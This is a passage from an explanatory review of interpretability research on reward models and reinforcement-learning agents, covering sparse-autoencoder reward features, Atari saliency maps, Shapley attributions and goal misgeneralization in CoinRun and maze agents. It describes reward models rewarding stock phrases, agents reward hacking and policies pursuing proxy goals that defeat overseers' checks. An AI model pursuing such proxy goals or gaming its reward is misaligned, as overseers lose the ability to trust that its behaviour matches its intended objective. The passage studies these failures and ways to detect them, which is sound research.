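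Another experiment in *reward-lens* shows that a concept's name can mislead. It extracted directions in Skywork's activations for six concepts by contrasting pairs of texts, then added each direction to the activations and measured the change in reward. Adding "confidence" raised the reward, and so did adding "hedging", its near opposite. Both directions may include something common to the contrasting texts, such as fluent writing, and the reward may respond to that.

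### Sparse-autoencoder features

A component such as an MLP does many jobs at once, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of *features*, chosen from a large dictionary so that only a few are active for any given text:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and c is a constant. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can name. At the last layer, the reward is approximately the sum of the terms fᵢ(w · dᵢ) plus a constant, so w · dᵢ is the number of points one unit of feature i adds.

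Interpretability researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters and found features that respond to the words "Thank you. No problem!" They tested these features with a question about the capital of France. Putting "Thank you" before the correct answer and "No problem!" after it raised the score considerably, although nobody had thanked the assistant. When the researchers switched off four of the features, the score for one wording of the answer returned to that of the plain answer. The score for another wording fell a long way but stayed above the plain answer's, so other parts of the network must also have been raising the score.

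Assistants rarely thank themselves, so the training data probably contained few or no such answers. The model may have learned a sensible preference for polite replies to thanks and then applied it where it didn't fit.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded the later layers, and attached a reward head directly to the features. The reward is exactly Σ zᵢwᵢ, a sum of one contribution per feature, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. This design did not reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, where their largest model scored 73.6 and a conventional model built on a similar Llama scored 71.8.

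GPT-4o labelled each feature after reading texts that activate it. A feature labelled as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. Another feature with a positive weight is labelled "Ethical considerations", but one of its three sample texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Someone who read only the label would think the model rewards ethical reasoning, when part of what it rewards may be a stock closing line.

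Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed elsewhere. Because the reward is a weighted sum, changing a weight can affect only the scores of texts in which that feature is active. The result therefore shows that the feature is active mainly on the right texts, but it doesn't show that the label describes the feature fully. In the largest model, about 190 features can be active at once, so a complete account of a single score could include about 190 labelled terms.

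### Telling whether an explanation is true

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, tested labels of this kind on new examples. A language model read each label and judged which examples fitted it, and they calculated the rank correlation between these judgements and the strength of the labelled part's response. The correlation was 0.063 on one dataset and 0.162 on another for the design by Zhang and colleagues, compared with 0.357 and 0.421 for their own new method. They were comparing their method with a rival's, which they trained only once. Even the higher correlations mean that the labels predict the responses loosely.

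Their reward model has 20 scoring heads, which it weights differently for each prompt. They labelled each head using the pairs of answers on which it contributed most to the difference in score. Removing a head changed the model's choice in only 1.3% of such pairs on one dataset and 7.2% on the other. As in *reward-lens*, a large contribution usually did not mean that the outcome depended on that head.

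Prediction on new examples and tests by intervention can count against an explanation but can't show that it is complete, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge about their own measures. A stricter test is to plant a preference in a model and see whether a method finds it. Christian and colleagues did this on a small scale to choose a measure of how two language models' preferences differ. They trained a Gemma language model to favour ten words related to authority, then kept the measure that best recovered those words. No comparable test exists for the rubrics from ARGO or the reasons from *RewardExplainer*, although an engineer could run one by training a reward model with a known bias.

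Even a true explanation of the reward would leave the policy uncertain. Developers usually penalize a policy for drifting from the language model it started as. Christian and colleagues give the policy that is optimal under this penalty:

π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

π_start is the starting model, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reward model scores the odd one 2 points higher, and β is 1. If the starting model writes the odd answer 10% of the time, the trained policy writes it 45% of the time. If the starting model writes it once in 10,000 times, training raises this only to about 7 in 10,000. With β at 5, however, the same rare answer would take over, at 69%. The reward model is identical in all three cases. Real training only approximates this formula, which adds to the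 uncertainty.

None of these studies trained a chat assistant on the reward model it had explained. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* leaves open how the biases it found interact with the starting model and the penalty. Christian and colleagues write that the inherited biases show up in the behaviour of trained assistants, but their evidence is the list of top-scoring tokens. Both *RewardExplainer* and Zhang and colleagues tested their improved reward models on benchmarks. Sodhi and colleagues call for experiments that edit a rubric, train a policy on the result and check whether the targeted behaviour changes. *reward-lens* proposes a harder test. Engineers would leave one aspect of quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the library to predict which aspect a policy will exploit, and then train the policy to check the prediction.

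## Atari agents: saliency maps of policies and value functions

Researchers can also examine the trained agent instead of the reward. Much of this work uses Atari games, where it is easy to compare a saliency map with the screen. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred parts of the screen and measured how the agent's network responded, a method that Michaud and colleagues later applied to learned rewards. The maps showed that some agents played well for bad reasons. But researchers seldom tested the conclusions they drew from such maps, and some conclusions failed when other researchers tested them.

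### Two maps from one network

The agents in these experiments had a single network with two kinds of output. The actor gives each available action a score, and a higher score makes the action more likely. The critic gives a forecast of the return, V. Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is close to 1 at a chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

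I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

Unlike a grey square, the blur adds no sharp edges to the picture. Greydanus and colleagues then compute two numbers for each point:

S_policy = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²
S_value = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here u is the list of action scores, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared changes. Repeating the calculation at points five pixels apart produces one map of the image regions that affected the action scores and another of those that affected the value estimate.

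The two maps can disagree completely. In this invented example, a Breakout agent can move left, stay or move right.

| Blurred region | Left | Stay | Right | Forecast | Policy saliency | Value saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | – | – |
| Ball | 3 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bricks | 1 | 3 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| Score display | 3 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 0 |

Blurring the bricks lowers the value function's forecast of future points by 6 but doesn't change the policy's choice of action. The number of bricks affects how many points are still to come, but the paddle has to be in the same place either way. The ball mostly affects the choice of action.

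The score display has the highest policy saliency in the table, but blurring it does not change the agent's behaviour. Blurring it raises all three action scores by 2, and the probability of each action depends only on the differences between those scores.

### Good play for bad reasons

To check their saliency maps against a known answer, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert on frames where a few added pixels encoded the expert's move. Control agents saw random pixels in the same place. Both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games tested.

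The maps also helped when 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout and judged which had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the control agent rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. About 42% still chose the wrong agent or couldn't tell.

In Ms. Pac-Man, policy saliency maps showed that several partly trained agents depended on the corridors they had cleared and not on the ghosts. This led the researchers to look for a fault in the reward, and they found that it was zero when a ghost caught the agent. They did not add a penalty and retrain to test whether this was the cause. An agent that gets caught also loses future points, so a reward of zero is not obviously wrong.

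Their account of Pong has the same weakness. As the ball approached, the agent depended on little besides its own paddle. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the opponent.

### Moving the tunnel

Untested conclusions of this kind were common. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) started from 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

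Atrey and colleagues suggest stating every claim in the same form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. Researchers can then alter the objects and check the prediction. Atrey and colleagues did this in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. The game then draws an ordinary screen, whereas blurring part of the screen creates an image that the game would never produce.

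The researchers used three kinds of saliency map to test three hypotheses about agents they had trained. One was the popular idea that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the bricks. The tunnel was bright on the map, and if this idea were right, a tunnel elsewhere should have been bright too. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks or shifted them sideways, the saliency pattern changed, and moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore it.

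Another test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as resetting it at intervals or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's return changed, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. Across the interventions, changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in return, at 0.04 to 0.27.

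Enemies in Amidar also seemed more salient when they were close to the player. But when the enemies were moved nearer or farther away, the correlation between distance and salience was close to zero, ranging from −0.06 to 0.04 across the five enemies.

Some of these results are stronger evidence against the maps than others. The Amidar agent did depend on the displayed score, as its saliency suggested, but the map didn't show which changes would do the most harm. In the other two tests, Atrey and colleagues measured how the map changed, not where the agent aimed or whether it escaped. Those tests undermine the explanations people drew from the maps, but they don't establish what the agents had learned. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration, but that explanations need other evidence.

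### Maps tied to the chosen action

One way to improve the maps is to ignore changes that don't affect the choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows why with a chess position in which the best move uses a bishop to trap two enemy pieces. Removing the white queen makes every move worse, so older methods mark the queen as important even though it plays no part in the trap.

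Their method, SARFA, uses the agent's *action values*, which forecast the return for each possible action. It converts them into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when a feature is removed. Call this fall Δp. It also measures how much the removal rearranges the shares of the other actions among themselves, using the KL divergence D. The saliency is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D)

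A feature has high saliency only if removing it lowers the score of the chosen action in particular. If the action scores in the Breakout example were action values, the ball would have a saliency of 0.79, and the bricks and the score display would both have 0.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players. The players solved 57% without a saliency map, 72% with SARFA maps, 41% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with maps from another older method. Puri and colleagues describe this last method as marginally better than no map, although the players solved fewer puzzles with it than without one.

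A saliency map's usefulness to people solving chess puzzles is weak evidence about the agent, though. A map that marks the important pieces in a position will help a player whether or not the agent's network used them.

A more direct check is to destroy what the agent has learned and see whether the map changes. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, replaced the parameters of agents' networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. They redrew the maps for 1,000 states in each of four games. Maps made with the original blur method depended less on the output layer than those made with simple occlusion, even though that layer produces the action values. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the network and still mislead.

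Huber and colleagues also tested whether the regions marked as most important were enough to restore the agent's output when the rest of the screen was hidden. They measured this separately for the agent's estimate of the situation's value and for the advantage of the chosen action over others. The methods performed quite differently on the two measures, so a method that explains an agent's value estimate well may not explain its choice of action well.

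### Shapley values for actions, returns and forecasts

Blurring one region at a time can miss features that substitute for each other, because removing either one alone changes nothing. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, address this by adding features in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes:

φᵢ = E[v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

The result depends on what v measures. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that applying the formula to a value function explains neither how an agent behaves nor how well it performs. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), they separate three targets:

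- **Behaviour:** v is the probability that the agent takes a given action when it knows only some features.
- **Outcome:** v is the return the agent would earn if it had to act on only those features in the current state.
- **Prediction:** v is a forecast made from only those features, while the agent itself still uses all of them.

A feature can matter to one target and not to another.

| Feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
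|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's row, in a grid where north is always best | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Arrow on a road sign, where both turns are equally good | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Clue after the first guess in a small Mastermind game | Large, positive | Large, positive | Large, negative |

In the grid, the agent loses 1 point per move and gains 10 at the exit, so its return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper one. If the row is unknown, the best forecast of the return is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the forecast to 8, but the agent goes north either way.

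Tic-tac-toe shows the opposite problem. When an optimal agent plays a perfect opponent, every game is a draw and the forecast is always 0. Every square therefore gets a prediction value of 0, including the two squares with the opposing marks that force the agent to block, even though those two get the highest outcome values.

The road sign example also shows a weakness in the method. The car follows the arrow and ignores the distance on the sign. To estimate what the car would do without the arrow, Beechey and colleagues average its behaviour over the states it visits at that distance. In the example's two states, the distance always predicts the arrow, so the arrow and the distance each get a behaviour value of 0.25. The same would happen with the two thermometers in the first section, which always agreed during training. Combining arrows and distances independently would correctly give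 the distance a value of 0, but it can also put the policy in situations that never occur. The weakness is serious for an overseer worried about goal misgeneralization, because the wrong goal may depend on a cue that always accompanied the right one.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 Minesweeper game, with about 175,000 states, as near the feasible limit. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the values instead. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) reduces Atari screens to 16 learned features, then uses Shapley values to build decision trees that imitate the agents. One tree begins by testing whether feature 12 is at most about 14,173. A person can follow this rule but can't tell from it what feature 12 corresponds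 to on the screen.

### Saliency tracked through training

More recent work combines saliency maps with the kind of experiment that Atrey and colleagues called for. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency of the pixels in each object and tracked the totals during training. They used the same screens throughout, so any change in the totals came from changes in the network.

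In Breakout, saliency shifted early in training from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle for agents trained with each of four algorithms. By the end, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy and a critic together.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any of them. The maps had correctly indicated which agents would be vulnerable, even though some of these agents scored similarly on the normal game.

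The team also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Saliency maps of the trained agents still highlighted this ball to some extent. When the agents could reach only one ball, they usually chose the rewarded one but sometimes went for the other. Someone looking only at the reward function would not have expected this behavior.

For A2C and PPO, the saliency totals come from a layer that the actor and critic share, so they can't separate what influenced the agent's choice of action from what influenced its value estimate. The evidence that the agents' play depended on the salient objects comes from the behavioural tests.

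### Rerunning the task with inputs removed

An input that barely affects a robot's next movement can still determine whether the task succeeds. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measured such delayed effects in a robot policy that receives two camera views, the arm's position and a written instruction. For each of 30 simulated tasks, they divided a successful run into three to six phases. They reran the task from the start, replacing selected inputs during selected phases with an average image, an average position or an empty instruction. Each rerun continued to the end, so the robot had to deal with the consequences of its altered movements.

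The method assigns every combination of input and phase a Shapley value for final success. Kim and Park tested the resulting rankings by removing the top one to five combinations, which should cause failure, and by keeping only those combinations, which should restore some success. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Ranking method | Removing top inputs | Keeping only top inputs |
|---|---|---|
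| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within one phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Removing one combination and rerunning | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| One-step sensitivity | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

One-step sensitivity, like a policy saliency map, measures how much the immediate action changes. It did much better than chance but clearly worse than IMPACT-VLA. The comparison somewhat favours the methods based on reruns, because the test is also a rerun with the same replacements. In the removal test, removing one combination at a time did about as well as the full method, so most of the advantage there probably comes from rerunning the task rather than from Shapley values. The low scores in the last column mean that a few inputs were rarely enough for success.

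In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next. Inputs also compensated for each other. Among pairs that appeared to overlap, the later input's average contribution to success rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier one was missing. A map of a single moment in a normal run would not show this compensation. Kim and Park tested only one policy, in simulation, and started from successful runs, so it is unknown how well the method explains failures.

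### From a choice to a goal

Suppose one Breakout agent pursues points, another keeps the ball in play for as long as possible, and a third tries to clear the left side of the wall. When the ball falls to the left, all three move left because of the ball, so their policy maps could be identical. Their goals would become distinguishable only over many moves, for example when an agent could score more points by risking the ball.

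The critic is trained to predict the training reward under the current policy, whatever outcome that policy pursues. A value map therefore doesn't necessarily show the policy's goal, although it seems closer to a goal because the critic forecasts reward. In tic-tac-toe, the critic's forecast is constant even when a particular move is essential. Critic attribution can still provide clues about the goal, as in the CoinRun experiments in the next section.

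Identifying an agent's goal requires changing the situation and seeing which outcome the agent still reaches. Kim and Park report something close to this. For overlapping pairs of inputs, they found that in 62.5% of cases on average, the later input helped the robot succeed after the earlier one was lost, without returning the arm to its original path. This suggests that the policy was not just replaying a fixed movement. However, they counted only success at the intended task. If the correct place for an object were always the brightest spot on the table, a robot that had learned to aim for bright spots would score the same as one that had learned the correct place, until the light was moved.

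## CoinRun: a correct reward and a policy with another goal

Langosco and colleagues deliberately produced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and other hazards, and collects a single coin. The reward was correct throughout, so the problem was what the policy had learned from it.

### Moving the coin

The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result held across several training runs.

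An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins collected is hard to interpret without a baseline. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and stepping down to the right collected it in 55.50%.

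Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They support this with an example but give no count. In one level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin less often than expected from this baseline, so seeing the coin may have had some effect.

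When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it far less often in the tests. More randomization helped further.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. In one, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The team then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner. These agents found the cheese more often when it was moved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

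In another maze, the agent learned to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. Each test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked its path), so it followed colour rather than shape. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because the training reward was equally consistent with "reach yellow things" and "reach lines".

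A third kind of maze contained keys and chests. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

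Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path to distinguish a wrong goal from a simple breakdown. Either the agent is heading for some square, or it reacts in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of it. In an artificial 20 × 20 grid, paths to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. The method requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

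### What the reward could reveal

An engineer who inspected the CoinRun reward would have found that it rewarded only collecting the coin. Its EPIC distance from the intended reward would have been 0. If the engineer had moved the coin in a counterfactual input, the reward would have moved with it.

This might not be true of a reward model learned from the same levels. Such a model could have learned to score the wall instead of the coin, as the CoinFlipGoal model learned to score the absence of a visible goal. An agent that ran to the wall would then be reward hacking, even though it behaved exactly like Langosco and colleagues' agents.

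Armstrong and colleagues used this ambiguity to correct the agent. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from the training levels with unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins. It produced two rewards that both fitted the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one high-scoring image for each. After 100,000 more training steps on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two rewards, without any human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

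These agents trained on levels with moved coins and the original agent did not, so part of the gain may come from that training. ACE is also proprietary, so it is hard to judge whether it would find the relevant alternatives in a more complex task. Still, listing the rewards that fit the training data is a way to anticipate a wrong goal before examining the policy.

### Using the reward to find revealing levels

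A correct reward can also be used to identify the levels where a policy fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can do badly there under the correct reward. In CoinRun, most levels with a moved coin are distinguishing.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and one training level in 100 is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may leave it unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result that a policy can pass training while pursuing the wrong goal if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error that training tolerates.

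Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by the policy's regret, which they measure as the gap between its return and the best possible return on each level. A policy that runs past the coin has no regret when the coin is at the end and high regret when it is elsewhere, so an adversary that seeks high regret will keep selecting levels with moved coins. If training brings a policy's worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, and the policy can observe the whole level, then it loses at most ε on any mixture of levels. This guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, but they also prove a weaker bound for imperfect ones.

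They compared this approach with random sampling in three gridworlds. In versions of the cheese maze and the keys-and-chests task, random sampling led to the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough for other tasks.

In the cheese maze, every regret-based method tested learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. The strongest method altered existing levels to make new ones and calculated the best possible return exactly. It succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

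In practice, engineers often have to use the agent's own attempts to estimate the best possible return. In keys and chests, the agent rarely did well on distinguishing levels, so this estimate was too low and the levels appeared to have little regret. The method that altered levels then did worse than random sampling. The methods also worked poorly when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, and they could find only levels that sampling or alteration produced.

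All of these methods can correct a wrong goal without explaining the policy, but only if somebody has already established that the reward is correct on the unusual levels too.

### The actor and critic learned different proxies

Langosco and colleagues also investigated the value function of their CoinRun agent. Its actor and critic shared the layers that process the image.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The average forecast was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The researchers caution that the maps alone can't show that the coin was unimportant. They also ignored whether each highlighted region appeared to raise or lower the forecast, because the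 signs were often hard to interpret.

The critic's results suggest that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. To test this, the team built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued right, although the critic's forecast was highest just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the actor better than "go to the wall".

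In the training levels, moving right always led to the wall, so the actor and critic could learn different rules without losing reward. The critic is used only during training, to help judge whether the actor's choices turned out better than expected. Someone who explained only the critic would have correctly identified what raised its forecast but made a wrong prediction for each of the 114 episodes.

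In training, the wall meant that the coin was a step or two away, so the critic's high forecast there was accurate. When the coin was gone, the critic still made the same forecast, which was now wrong. It may be too strong to say from this that the critic had a goal of its own.

### A coin detector in the value function

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an agent trained on the original CoinRun, before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. The agent failed only about one level in 200. They divided the critic's forecast of success among the activations of a hidden layer, then grouped these into features that respond to particular objects. Coins usually raised the forecast, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it. In one frame, the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the forecast rose from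 95% to 98%.

When researchers later ran the same published model on levels where the coin had been moved, the agent ran past the coin and continued to the end. Before that test, a reader could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the coin. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.

Hilton and colleagues had noticed that the network can divide credit between coins and long walls in many ways, because both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the forecast should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both methods would give the same forecasts in every training level but different forecasts once the coin and wall were apart. They used this example to explain odd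 signs in their maps, and did not suggest that the agent might ignore a moved coin.

They tested some of their features by changing the network's weights to remove those features. The table shows the share of 10,000 levels that each version of the network failed because of a particular hazard.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
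| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly affected the intended hazard. The rise in the last column may have occurred partly because enemies can change direction. When Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaws caused it to fail 32.20% of levels, so the network must have had ways to detect them other than those the edit removed.

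They did not report removing the coin feature, which would have been the most informative edit for identifying the goal. If the agent had still finished ordinary levels without that feature, this would have suggested that its behaviour did not depend on the coin. Researchers could have run this experiment without thinking of moving the coin.

### Requests for help at the wall

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs of the coin in a CoinRun agent's internal state. They let the agent hand control to an expert whenever it was uncertain about its next action. After they moved the coin, the agent rarely asked for help when it encountered the coin. It usually asked after it had missed the coin and reached the right-hand wall.

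They then trained two helpers, on levels where the coin had been moved, to decide when the expert should take over. One helper received the game image, and the other received only the agent's internal features from the layer before its output.

| Helper's input | Requests with coin present | Requests with coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

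The helper that received the image learned to ask when the coin appeared. The other tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were, whether or not a coin was there. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Asking near ledges worked so well that the second helper may not have needed a faint coin signal, even if one existed. The features also came from a late layer. An earlier layer might detect the coin, as Hilton and colleagues found in their agent, and later layers might discard that information because the policy doesn't need it. Training a simple classifier on each layer to detect the coin would be a more direct test.

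### Redirecting the maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the mouse agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 region of the maze. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

The team collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the corner to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path. The agent's choice therefore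 depended partly on the layout, so "go to the corner" is too simple a description of this agent.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network track the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations corresponding roughly to places in the maze. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the point where the paths divide. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly information about the cheese's location.

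Mini and colleagues could also often send the agent towards a chosen part of the maze by raising the single corresponding activation, out of 32,768 in the layer. The method worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. To measure its effect, they averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to each target. In small mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, so the network probably had other ways to track the cheese.

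These channels, which Mini and colleagues describe as representing a goal, may only represent where the cheese is. Holding a warm hand around a thermostat's thermometer turns the heater off without changing the target temperature. The edits may likewise have changed where the network detected cheese without changing how strongly it pursued the cheese. Another of the team's experiments fits this reading. Subtracting the difference between activations with and without cheese made the agent less likely to seek the cheese, often with the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, but adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more.

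*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined a later layer of the same network and found a channel that pushes the agent to go up. When the cheese was in its training region and the channel was highly active, going up almost always led to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, high activity often indicated the way to the corner instead, but the agent still went up about 95% of the time.

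The author then set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, where going up is rarely useful. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel contributed to the failure in those mazes. The same edit would remove a useful signal in mazes where the cheese is above the agent, so it isn't a general repair.

### Prediction and hindsight

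Most of these internal studies explained a failure the researchers already knew about. Trinh and colleagues chose CoinRun because its agents were known to ignore the coin, and Mini and colleagues chose the maze network because it sometimes went to the wrong place. Hilton and colleagues analyzed their agent before the failure was known, but did not predict it.

Researchers predicted the original failures to some extent by reasoning about the training levels. Langosco and colleagues took the ideas for the corner maze and the keys-and-chests task from earlier proposals by other researchers, who had reasoned that an agent might learn a goal that coincided with the reward in training. Researchers can identify possible wrong goals this way, but not which one an agent will learn. For example, nothing about the yellow line implied that the agent would pursue its colour rather than its shape.

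The maze team took precautions against hindsight. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout reports that the researchers each recorded their predictions during the project. Many of their experiments also tested hypotheses on new inputs. For instance, if a channel tracks the cheese, editing it should redirect the agent, and it often did. These are real predictions about the network, but they concern how a known failure works, not whether an unfamiliar agent will fail.

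### Reading a wrong rule from a decision tree

Failures are easier to predict when people can read the policy directly. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree to act as the policy. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the agent's observations, ending in an action. SYMPOL's tree is the policy that acts, whereas some other methods train a neural network to act and then a tree to imitate it, so the tree may differ from the policy.

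The team trained a tree to reach a goal in a small gridworld while avoiding lava. The tree solved the training task consistently, but the team could see from its rules that it had not learned the task correctly. To invent an example, a tree might have the rule "if the square ahead is empty, go forward; otherwise, turn right". That tree could reach a goal that never moves, but its rule doesn't refer to the goal. When the team moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. They then retrained it on varied layouts.

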